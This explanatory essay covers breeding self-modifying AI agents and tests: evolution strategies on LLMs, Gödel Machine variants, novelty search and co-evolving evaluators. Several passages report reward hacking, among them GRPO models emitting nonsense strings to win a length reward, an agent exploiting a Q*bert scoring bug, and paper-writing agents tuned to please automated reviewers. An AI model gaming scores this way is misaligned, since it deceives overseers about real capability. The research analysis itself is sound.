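Qiu and colleagues credit Tim Salimans and others with first scaling evolution strategies to deep networks, in 2017. Salimans's team got results comparable to reinforcement learning on control problems and games, but they used 10,000 copies per round and needed more data. Later experiments stayed at a few million weights or fewer. Theory gave little reason to try larger networks, since Vemula and others found that the difficulty of searching among weights grows with the square of their number.

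A language model on a pass-or-fail task is a good example of Minsky's mesas. Qiu and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). A tiny change in the weights then usually leaves the answer unchanged, but occasionally it changes one token, and every later token can change too.

They nevertheless improved all seven models tested on the Countdown puzzles, using 30 copies per round. The average gain was 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods given the same number of training evaluations. The table shows the results for four of the models alongside the best reinforcement learning result for each.

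| Model | Before | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The smallest Qwen model almost never solved a puzzle, so reinforcement learning had hardly any successes to reinforce. The evolution strategy changed the model itself, and some of the changed versions apparently produced results it could use.

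The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the researchers tuned each reinforcement learning run over a small grid of settings but kept the evolution strategy's settings the same throughout. But Countdown is only one kind of task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* applied the same kind of strategy to a quite different goal, though that doesn't establish a general advantage over reinforcement learning.

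Qiu and colleagues suspect that smoothing explains their results, but they say direct evidence is still missing. An evolution strategy draws noise once for each copy of the model, whereas reinforcement learning adds new noise at every token, so its noise builds up over a long answer. Smoothing also doesn't explain why 30 copies are enough for a model with billions of weights. Part of the reason may be that large pretrained models have many improved versions close to them. Where no improved version is close, the method would be in the wide flat region described in the table above.

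Their claim that evolution strategies are less prone to exploiting the score rests on a smaller experiment. They rewarded a Qwen model with 7 billion weights for short answers, by comparing each answer's length with that of the shortest correct one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless a penalty kept them close to their original behavior. Models trained with the evolution strategy didn't do this in any run, even without a penalty. At similar rewards, the evolution strategy also changed the model's behavior about half as much as GRPO did, and its rewards varied much less between runs.

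The proposed reason is that an exploit usually works only for very particular weights, so copies of the agent with slightly altered weights score badly. This is plausible for nonsense symbols, but some exploits are easy to reach from many starting weights. An evolution strategy also produced the agent that found the scoring bug in Q\*bert. Smoothing favors behavior that survives small changes to the weights, whether or not the breeder wanted it.

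### Edits that take failures into account

Adding a little noise works for weights, but source code isn't a set of numbers that can all be shifted slightly. Breeders of programs therefore now create children by having a language model read the parent's code and propose an edit that makes sense as a whole.

Adding a time limit to an agent's command tool, for example, might require a new setting, a changed function call and a message for commands that run too long. Each change alone would do nothing or cause an error. A language model can write all three at once, and the agent then behaves as before except on slow commands. The edit changes a lot of text but makes only a small, useful change in behavior. In Minsky's terms, the language model provides a different heuristic connection, in which two agents are neighbors if one sensible edit turns the first into the second.

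AlphaEvolve is the best-known system that uses language models this way, though it evolves algorithms rather than agents. Later systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and ELITE, apply the idea to agents' own code.

A language model can also tailor its edits to particular failures, because it can interpret error messages that random mutation cannot use. Zhou and colleagues point out that coding agents also leave logs of the searches, edits and retries that came before each patch. This evidence is incomplete because a passing test checks only some behavior, and a language model can draw too general a lesson from one repair. A failed attempt can still contain a correct diagnosis.

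### The Mendel Gödel Machine

Most systems that evolve coding agents show the language model one failure at a time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, argue that this wastes much of the archive, which holds records of many agents attempting many tasks. Their system selects parents in the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine but has three kinds of edit:

- **Clonal mutation** shows the agent one of its own failures and asks it to fix the general fault behind it. Earlier systems relied on this kind of edit.
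- **Reaction-norm mutation** compares the same agent's records on two tasks, at least one of which it failed. The name comes from the biological term for how one genotype behaves in different environments. A fault that shows up in both records is less likely to be an accident of one task.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** compares two agents from different branches of the family tree on the same task. If one succeeded, the other studies how it did so. If both failed, the agent from the stronger branch gets the edit.

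In hybridization, the agent being edited has to work out what another agent did differently and write its own version. Despite its name, hybridization doesn't copy code from one agent into the other.

When the archive doesn't yet contain suitable records for a comparison, the system falls back on clonal mutation. Otherwise it picks at random among the available kinds of edit, with weights the experimenter sets. When choosing which task to test next, it gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed, which makes it more likely that agents from different branches will have attempted the same task. The comparisons need no additional task runs because they use records the search would have collected anyway.

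#### A model of tasks that need several parts

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of comparison with a simplified model. An agent has *L* parts, each either right or wrong, and *d* of them are wrong. Every task needs *k* parts, such as finding the right file, editing it and checking the result, and the agent passes only if all *k* are right. Its chance of passing a random task is

$$P=\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^{k}$$

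The table works this out for 100 parts and tasks that need five of them.

| Wrong parts | Tasks passed | Gain from one repair | Expected extra passes in 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.03% | 0.009 points | 0.005 |
| 50 | 3.1% | 0.33 points | 0.2 |
| 20 | 32.8% | 2.1 points | 1.3 |
| 5 | 77.4% | 4.2 points | 2.5 |

All the repairs are equally good, but early ones barely change the score. An agent with many faults is effectively on a plateau, and a breeder who relied on selection alone would often discard a child with a correct repair. So it matters a great deal how often an edit repairs a real fault.

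In the model, the language model looks at the evidence and settles on a set of suspected parts. If it repairs a wrong part with probability *s* once it has picked one, an edit succeeds with probability

$$p=s\times\text{(share of the suspected parts that are wrong)}$$

Suppose *s* is 50% and an agent fails a task because one of the five parts it needs is wrong. After a single failure, any of the five could be at fault, so the chance of a repair is 0.5 × 1/5, or 10%. If the agent fails another task for the same reason, and the two tasks share only two parts, the chance rises to 0.5 × 1/2, or 25%. Comparing the agent with a successful one can help in the same way. If the two agents differ in only two of the five parts, the fault must be in one of those two.

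Comparison can also mislead when an agent fails two tasks for different reasons. The parts that both tasks need may all be fine, in which case the chance of a repair falls to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that both kinds of comparison work better than examining a single failure, but the proof assumes that the comparison is sound.

The researchers also simulated the search with edits that sometimes damaged correct parts. The Mendel version converged faster and got closer to the ideal agent whenever comparing two records improved the chance of a repair, and otherwise performed much like the Huxley version. The researchers chose the size of that improvement, so the simulation shows how much the search would gain from better diagnosis, but not whether a real language model diagnoses better from two records than from one. The simulation also treats each part as right or wrong regardless of the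 others, which is seldom true of code.

#### From 50.8% to 93.3%

In the experiments with real agents, both systems started from the same agent and used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the language model. Each had 200 task runs and 24 edits. The researchers ran one search on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and another on a 60-task subset of Polyglot. They then tested the evolved agents on other benchmarks and with other language models, without further evolution.

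| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The same subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | The same subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | The same subset, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
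| SWE-bench Verified | The same subset, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

The Mendel agent scored 93.3% on all 225 Polyglot tasks, almost exactly its score on the subset. It must therefore have done about as well on the tasks that hadn't guided the search, so the gain didn't come from memorizing the subset. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in place of Qwen.

The Polyglot gain over the Huxley version is about nine tasks, which is unlikely to come from luck in the final test alone. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks, which could easily be chance. The two systems took similar amounts of time, and their edits used similar numbers of tokens, so extra computation doesn't explain the results. But each comparison seems to rest on a single search per system, and another search might have found a very different agent.

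The researchers also repeated the Polyglot search with one kind of comparison removed at a time. The score was 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization. The Huxley version, which has neither kind of comparison, scored 77.9%. The lower score without hybridization seems more likely to come from variation between searches than from reaction-norm mutation being harmful on its own and very helpful in combination. That variation makes the ranking of the two kinds of edit unreliable. The full system still beat all three alternatives by at least 13 points.

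### The judge and the editor

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps Lamb's division of labor only for the judge. It chooses parents by how many tasks each agent passed and failed, which doesn't require anyone to understand the agents' code. But the editor has to read the parent's code and the records of what the parent and other agents did.

Minsky wrote that hard learning problems need a graded sequence of easier ones first, unless the learner has "advanced resources, given initially" or can explore on the scale of biological evolution. A pretrained language model is such a resource, but its usefulness depends on what it already knows. Liu and colleagues warn that a model specialized in coding but weaker at general reasoning may diagnose failures less well.

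Using a language model to edit agents also creates a new way to overfit. Random mutations are unrelated to the test until selection acts on them, but a language model that reads failures from a fixed set of tasks can write edits for those tasks directly. The same tasks may be used to prompt an edit, to decide whether the edited agent becomes a parent, and to calculate the final score. Zhou and colleagues caution that reusing related tasks in these roles can make adaptation to the evaluator look like general progress.

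## What a fixed test costs

A test has several parts, and an experimenter can change some of them during a search while keeping the others fixed.

| Part of the test | In the cleaning-robot example | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The 20 rooms | Use 20 rooms the robots haven't seen |
| Difficulty | How cluttered the rooms are | Add furniture as the robots improve |
| Scoring rule | One point for each clean room | Give more points for large rooms |
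| Criterion of success | What counts as a clean room | Check for dust as well as visible dirt |

Lamb's plan in *Self-improving intelligence* kept the judge's rules fixed but let the challenges change. Some new challenges would be harder, and others would target a particular weakness. An agent could become a parent only if it had scored better than its own parent. If the challenges had become harder in the meantime, a more capable child could score lower than its parent once did. To compare them fairly, the judge would have to retest the parent on the new challenges.

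Keeping the whole test fixed avoids that problem. But a fixed test can lead the search in the wrong direction, and it can stop separating good agents from better ones.

### A maze with a dead end

Suppose a breeder scores maze robots by how close to the goal they finish. One corridor runs straight toward the goal but ends at a wall. The route that reaches the goal starts by leading away from it.

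| Where the robot stops | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|
| Start | 10 m |
| First bend of the real route | 14 m |
| Halfway along the real route | 9 m |
| End of the dead-end corridor | 2 m |
| Goal | 0 m |

A robot in the dead end outscores every robot on the real route until one of them gets within 2 meters of the goal. It is at a local optimum, meaning no small change improves its score, although a better solution exists farther away. This deception is worse than a plateau because selection removes the robots that have started on the real route, whereas on a plateau the population can still drift.

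Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried to avoid deception by not rewarding progress toward the goal at all. Their method, novelty search, rewards agents for doing something new:

1. Record what each agent did. In the maze, this is the point where the robot stopped.
2. Compare it with the behavior of the current population and of an archive of earlier agents that were new in their time.
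3. Give the agent a novelty score, which is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviors.
4. Choose the agents with the highest novelty scores as parents, and add any that are new enough to the archive.

In symbols, the novelty of behavior *x* is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is its *i*th-nearest neighbor. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop.

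Lehman and Stanley bred small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm with three ways of choosing parents and tested up to 250,000 robots in each run.

| Basis for choosing parents | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

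Selecting robots by closeness to the goal worked in the medium maze, though it took about three times as many tests as selecting for novelty. In the hard maze, where robots had to move much farther from the goal before they could reach it, selecting by closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random.

Novelty search also did better than selection for distance on a two-legged walking robot. Walking needs a rhythmic swing of the legs, but early attempts at this swing make the robot fall, so a distance score penalizes them. Over 50 runs, the best walkers averaged 4.04 meters with novelty search and 2.88 meters with selection for distance. The single best walker went 13.7 meters with novelty search, compared with 6.8 meters with selection for distance.

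### Where novelty search fails

Novelty search depends on a good description of behavior, which somebody has to choose. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal, so the search could overlook one that had started on the correct route.

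Describing each robot's behavior by 200 positions along its path, instead of just the last one, didn't significantly slow novelty search. But when two outer walls of the hard maze were removed, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection by closeness to the goal in 2. Outside the maze, a robot could always reach a new place by setting off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about getting around walls.

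A large space of possible behavior is a problem for novelty search when agents can easily behave in new but useless ways. That seems likely for coding agents, which can write an endless variety of patches that don't work. Novelty search also doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest passing its best results to an ordinary score-based search, or rewarding novelty and performance together.

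### Breeding the skull a second time

The Picbreeder skull, discussed earlier for its orderly network, is another example of deception. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to recreate six images that visitors had bred on the site. They used Picbreeder's algorithm and type of network, but had a program choose the parents by how closely their pictures matched the target. They did 20 runs for each image, each lasting up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures.

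| Image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

The visitors who bred the skull saw 15 pictures per generation, or about 1,100 along its line of descent, while a failed run tested 4.5 million.

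The matching program itself worked reasonably well. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network layout for the simplest image and left only the five connection weights to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. The difficulty was that an image's ancestors often look nothing like it. The skull's ancestors included pictures resembling a crescent, a donut and a dish. A program that selects for resemblance to a skull would discard them, and measuring resemblance more accurately would make it discard them sooner.

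This is good evidence that resemblance to a goal can be a poor guide to reaching it, but weaker evidence that a breeder would do better without a goal. The researchers picked the skull as a target after it appeared, and the visitors were never asked to produce one. Woolley and Stanley call it "virtually impossible" for a person to breed the skull again from scratch. Picbreeder is good at finding interesting pictures of some kind, but a breeder who needs an agent that repairs software can't accept just any interesting result.

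### When everyone passes

A fixed test can also become too easy. If a share *p* of the population passes a task, the chance that it separates two randomly chosen agents is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Agents that pass each task | Chance that a task separates two agents | Separating tasks in a 60-task test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 18% | 10.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 30 |
| 90% | 18% | 10.8 |
| 99% | 2% | 1.2 |
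| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The table is symmetrical, so a test that nearly every agent passes is as uninformative as one that nearly every agent fails. Researchers call the first case saturation.

Scores on Polyglot neared the maximum in about a year, rising from 14.2% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent in 2025 to 96.9% for the Mendel Gödel Machine's best in 2026, which left only seven exercises unsolved. Some of the rise came from breeding and some from the newer language model that the later agent ran on. A fixed test can lose much of its value just because the language model inside the agents has improved.

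A test can also stop guiding selection when all the agents pass and fail the same tasks, even if their scores are far from perfect. The tasks that every agent passes could be replaced with new ones, which is the idea behind a study of agents that write mathematical proofs.

### Replacing the tasks that everyone solves

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) compared a fixed test with one that became harder as the agents improved. The agents could rewrite their own prompts, tools and working methods, but they always used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A proof counted only if the proof checker Lean accepted it, so the criterion of success never changed. The starting agent was deliberately simple and made one attempt at each proof.

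The test had 76 tasks at three levels. At the start, 27 were warm-up problems that need a single step, 46 came from miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and three came from PutnamBench, a harder collection based on a university competition. The starting agent solved 28 of the 76. After each generation, the program updated the test as follows:

1. Find the champion, the agent with the highest score. If it solved less than 30% of the current tasks, leave the test alone.
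2. Otherwise, retire up to six tasks that every agent in that generation solved, beginning with the lowest level.
3. For each retired task, look at the champion's success rate on that level. If the rate is at least 70%, bring in a task from the next level. If not, bring in a new task from the same level.
4. Count a new task as unsolved, and recalculate the success rate before replacing the next task.
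5. Test the champion again on the new set of tasks.

Step 4 keeps the test from becoming hard too quickly. Suppose the champion has solved 20 of 27 warm-up problems, or 74%, and six of those 20 are due for retirement. The program replaces the first four with harder problems, which lowers the champion's rate on the remaining 23 warm-up problems to just under 70%. It therefore replaces the last two with other warm-up problems. The program also prefers new tasks from areas of mathematics in which the population has failed most, much as Lamb wanted to target weaknesses.

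Step 5 puts scores from different generations on one scale. If the champion's score is $r_t$ on the old test and $r_{t+1}$ on the new one, the difficulty coefficient *c* changes to

$$c_{t+1}=c_t\,\frac{r_t}{r_{t+1}}$$

and each agent's adjusted score is its raw score multiplied by *c*. (The program never lets the divisor fall below 0.1.) Suppose *c* is 1 and the champion drops from 40% on the old test to 32% on the new one. The coefficient becomes 1.25, and the champion's adjusted score stays at 0.40. A child that solves 36% of the new tasks gets 0.45, so it ranks above the champion.

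Over 15 generations, the coefficient rose from 1.00 to 3.17. Li and colleagues then compared agents from both searches on 244 held-out miniF2F problems.

| Agent | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 12.7% |
| Fixed test, two highest scorers | 32.0% and 26.6% |
| Changing test, generation 2 | 38.9% |
| Changing test, generation 9 | 11.9% |
| Changing test, generation 13 | 40.6% |
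| Changing test, generation 15 | 45.1% |

Li and colleagues think the fixed test put little selection pressure on the agents once they had mastered a stable subset of its tasks. Later changes mostly protected or slightly improved the same solutions. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is too small to establish it. Each kind of search was run only once. The researchers also tried nine agents from the changing search on the held-out problems and only two from the fixed one, which gave the changing search more chances at a high result. Its generation 2 agent already beat both fixed-test agents when the coefficient was only 1.11. Just over half of the final lead had therefore appeared before the test became much harder, so some of that lead may be luck.

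The adjusted scores were also less comparable than intended. Calculated from the published coefficients, the adjusted scores of the agents listed for generations 2 and 9 were both between 0.68 and 0.69, yet one agent solved 38.9% of the held-out problems and the other 11.9%. One weakness is that the scale depends on a single agent. Selection favors lucky agents, so a champion will often do worse when retested, even if the new tasks are no harder. The formula counts that drop as added difficulty, and such errors multiply over the generations.

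Making the tasks harder didn't change the scoring rule, which gave no credit for partial proofs. Several agents tried to split theorems into smaller lemmas, prove those and combine the results. They usually failed at the last step, and selection dropped them in favor of agents that wrote a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again. Yet Goedel-Architect, a hand-designed agent, plans its proofs as a network of lemmas and solves 99.2% of the same held-out problems. It uses a different language model, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, this looks like a case of deception, where early versions of a better method score worse than the mature version of a weaker one.

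### Opponents that change

Co-evolution makes a test harder without anyone having to collect new tasks, because the agents' scores depend on other agents that are also evolving. In 1994 Karl Sims, whose falling creatures appeared earlier, also bred creatures to fight over a cube. Two of them started on opposite sides of it and had eight simulated seconds to get control. If they finished at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the cube, the first creature's score was

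$$f_1=1+\frac{d_2-d_1}{d_1+d_2}$$

A creature 1 meter from the cube scored 1.5 if its opponent was 3 meters from the cube, and the opponent scored 0.5. Most runs had two species that bred separately, and each creature faced the best member of the other species from the previous generation.

Some creatures evolved to push their opponent away, and others to cover the cube with their bodies. One of the most successful strategies was to bat the cube aside with one arm and catch it with the other. In some runs the lead switched many times between the two species, as each evolved a counter to the other's latest strategy.

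But co-evolution often goes wrong, and Lehman and Stanley list three common failures. The first is cycling. Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A population can move from C to B to A and back to C, defeating its predecessor every time without improving overall. The second occurs when one side wins every contest. If the judge records only wins and losses, all the winners have the same score and so do all the losers, so selection can't improve either side. In one of Sims's runs, one species succeeded early and the other never found an effective reply, though his formula still gave a higher score to a loser that got closer to the cube. The third is a standoff in which both sides are still poor at the task but neither can gain by any small change.

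Scores in co-evolution are also a poor measure of progress. In Sims's contests the two scores always add up to 2, so the average is 1 in every generation, whether the creatures can barely crawl or can carry the cube away. A score of 1.5 may come from a strong creature or a weak opponent. To compare creatures from different runs, Sims later had the best ones compete against each other.

### Evaluators that change

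Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, go further and breed the evaluator too. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. In this system, a language-model agent that reviews papers, grades proofs or checks code can be part of the judge. The search runs in periods called epochs:

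1. Freeze one evaluator for the whole epoch, so that every agent faces the same criterion.
2. Breed new agents and new evaluators together. Score the agents with the frozen evaluator, and score the new evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the epoch, replace the frozen evaluator only if a new one does better on those examples.
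4. Erase all the scores that depended on the old evaluator. Keep the agents and any scores that came from elsewhere.

The fixed test is still used, but now to evaluate the judges. Step 3 compares cautious estimates of the success rates, so that a short lucky record doesn't win. Iacob and colleagues plot the 5th percentile for one search, and by that estimate 9 successes in 10 count as about 64%, while 85 in 100 count as about 78%.

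On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, agents had to pass the benchmark's tests, and an evolving code reviewer also scored them. The best agent from this search solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks. A search with a fixed evaluator and no reviewer reached 75.0%, and the unmodified language model, GPT-6 Astra at the same low effort setting, reached 68.8%. The two searches were about level at equal cost until the one with the fixed evaluator stopped improving. Because the first search both added a reviewer and let it change, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting it change.

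A smaller experiment changed only the tasks. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and in one version a growing obstacle appeared in the robot's path. The held-out task was jumping. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without it, and the average held-out score was 0.365 with the obstacle and 0.306 without. Five searches per version is a small sample, but it gives better evidence about changing difficulty than a single search would.

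Changing the evaluator matters most for tasks that have no benchmark, such as writing scientific papers. Iacob and colleagues bred writing agents on similar budgets, some with a fixed reviewer and others with an evolving one, and then had four automated reviewers judge the agents' papers.

| Reviewer | Papers accepted, fixed reviewer during breeding | Papers accepted, evolving reviewer |
|---|---|---|
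| Sakana's reviewer prompt | 1% | 2% |
| Best published HyperAgents reviewer | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer bred in the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% |
| Reviewer bred in the evolving search | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

All four automated reviewers preferred the second writer, including three that hadn't come from its own search. But they disagreed widely about how good the papers were, and no human reviewed them. The writers have also learned to satisfy automated reviewers, which may not be the same as writing good papers.

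The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. In the evolving search, papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted became examples for its successors to reject. The resulting reviewer no longer favored AI writing and accepted about 30% of both kinds of paper. This was too strict, since half of the human papers in the dataset had actually been accepted. At 80% accuracy, it was also less accurate than the lenient reviewer.

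Results for mathematical proofs were mixed. The best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline, but it earned full marks less often (48.3% compared with 55.0%). When Iacob and colleagues left their own evolved grader out of the panel, the averages were nearly equal.

### Why keep a test fixed

Fixed tests make scores comparable, which is why Fu and colleagues gave every agent the same 50 Polyglot tasks. In the Red Queen system, coding agents can be compared across epochs because the benchmark's tests never change. Agents that write papers have no fixed test, so the system can identify only the best writer of each epoch.

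A fixed test is also easier for other researchers to reproduce. They can run the same tasks on a new agent years later and compare the results. If someone adds challenges while the search is running, as Lamb planned, repeating the experiment requires a record of every version of the test and when it was introduced.

The most important advantage is that the population can't lower the standard. A creature in Sims's contests could get a high score because its opponents were bad, and an evolving reviewer could come to give high scores to whatever the current writers produce. In the proof study, Lean rejects false proofs however the tasks change. Iacob and colleagues had no equivalent of Lean for scientific papers, so they tied their reviewers to human decisions.

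The test that selects parents doesn't have to be the one that measures progress. Li and colleagues changed the selection test but kept the measuring test fixed, and without its 244 held-out problems they couldn't have shown that changing the selection test helped. Even Ren and colleagues, whose search used no benchmark tasks, measured its results on fixed benchmarks. The measuring test stays independent only while nobody uses it to choose agents, so picking the best of nine agents on held-out problems already compromises its independence.

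Tests used only for measurement also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. Goedel-Architect scores 99.2% on miniF2F, which leaves only two of the 244 problems for better provers to solve. Scores on a harder collection won't be comparable with the earlier ones unless researchers run the same agents on both. Using many agents of different strengths, instead of only the best one, would keep a single lucky result from distorting the comparison.

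## Does the best performer make the best parent?

A test can rank agents correctly and still be a poor guide to which of them should have children. In this invented example, three agents have each had several:

| Agent | Own score | Children's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 48% | −2 points |
| Y | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Z | 10% | 30% | +20 points |

Suppose agent X performs best, agent Y has the best children, and agent Z's children improve most on their parent. In *Self-improving intelligence*, Lamb required a parent to produce offspring more intelligent than itself. That rule excludes X, whose children don't surpass it, but doesn't decide between Y and Z. Selecting by improvement would favor Z, probably because its faults were the easiest to fix. Y is the better choice for a breeder who wants strong agents soon.

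Heritability isn't enough to identify the best parent, because it is an average over the population and two parents with equal scores can still have very different children. An agent that rewrites itself passes on its code but also writes the changes to it, and such an agent could do well on the test but be bad at editing.

### Bulls and their daughters' milk

Dairy breeders face an extreme version of this problem, because a bull gives no milk. They solved it with progeny testing, in which they mate a young bull with many cows, wait for his daughters to produce milk, and rank him by the daughters' yields.

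Breeders measure the accuracy of such a ranking by its correlation with the bull's breeding value, the worth of the genes he passes on. For *n* daughters with different mothers and a heritability of $h^2$, the standard formula is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{n h^2}{4+(n-1)h^2}}$$

Each daughter gets only half her genes from the bull. Her mother's genes, her feed and her luck also affect her yield, but these effects average out as the number of daughters grows. An animal's own record has an accuracy of *h*. With a heritability of 0.3, which is typical for milk yield, the formulas give:

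| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One daughter | 0.27 |
| Five daughters | 0.54 |
| The animal's own record, if it has one | 0.55 |
| Ten daughters | 0.67 |
| 50 daughters | 0.90 |
| 100 daughters | 0.94 |

So it takes six daughters to give a better estimate than a single record of the animal itself. The bull is also about five years old by the time his daughters have been born, grown up, calved and been milked for a season.

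The delay matters because breeders want progress per year, which is proportional to accuracy divided by the length of a generation. For a trait that a bull shows himself, such as growth, with the same heritability, selecting on his own record with a two-year generation gives 0.55/2, or 0.27. Waiting for 50 offspring with a six-year generation gives 0.90/6, or 0.15. The more accurate method therefore produces little more than half as much progress per year. Since about 2009, dairy breeders have increasingly chosen young bulls by DNA tests, which they calibrated on older bulls with tested daughters.

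### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents mainly by their own scores, but never only the top scorer. It keeps an archive of past agents, any of which may become a parent later. Zhang and colleagues started it with one coding agent and ran 80 iterations, each of which produced one new agent:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give a separate language model, o1, the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. The model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a software request.
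3. Have the parent carry out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child. If it can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise discard it.

In step 2, o1 also received the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. Answers could have leaked into the agents' code this way, but the researchers checked the logs and changes and found no sign of it.

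The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score α, from 0 to 1, and on *n*, the number of its children that can still edit code. Each agent gets the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance is its share of the total weight. An archive of three agents might look like this:

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|
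| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The best performer loses its lead because it already has four working children. The formula counts working children but ignores how good they are, so four excellent children reduce a parent's chance of being selected as much as four poor ones. In a progeny test, by contrast, excellent offspring would count in the parent's favor. The formula is meant to spread the search over many lineages.

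In the SWE-bench search, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best agent solved 50.0%. A separate search on Polyglot raised the share of the full benchmark solved from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing single strings. They had also begun making several attempts at a task and using a language model to pick the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the method removed. One version kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent. Another kept the archive but had the original agent write every change, even when later agents were better at coding. A third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The Polyglot scores in this table come from the 50 tasks used in the search.

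| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |

The last row is the most direct evidence on whether the best performer makes the best parent. Always breeding from the top scorer did better than having no archive but scored about 10 points below the full system on SWE-bench. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap on Polyglot, because three runs of the full system on that benchmark averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs of the other versions. The top scorer could also be a bad choice for reasons unrelated to its skill as a parent. It may have been lucky on the test, and breeding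 from it repeatedly leaves little variety.

In the winning SWE-bench lineage, the agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, yet both had descendants that beat every earlier agent. A breeder who always picked the top scorer would have passed over both. The drops in score may be smaller than they look, because noise in the test will often make a child seem worse than an equally good parent.

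One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for a run without the archive or without self-editing. The gains from the SWE-bench run carried over to other language models and to Polyglot, as described earlier. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred less well. It scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 32.0% for the first agent, and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6%. Each gain is about three tasks out of 225, so much of what the search found was probably useful only to o3-mini.

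Zhang and colleagues base the design on an explicit assumption that agents with higher scores on coding tasks are better at modifying themselves, because self-modification is also a coding task. The table gives this some support. When evolved agents wrote the changes, 51.3% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent wrote them all. But a child that can still edit code isn't necessarily better than its parent, and an agent that is good at fixing other people's bugs may be bad at choosing changes to its own design.

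### Scoring a whole lineage

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption and found it weak. They borrowed the biologist Julian Huxley's term *clade*, which means an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade-metaproductivity of an agent *a* is the expected score of the best agent its clade will contain when the search ends:

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\Big]$$

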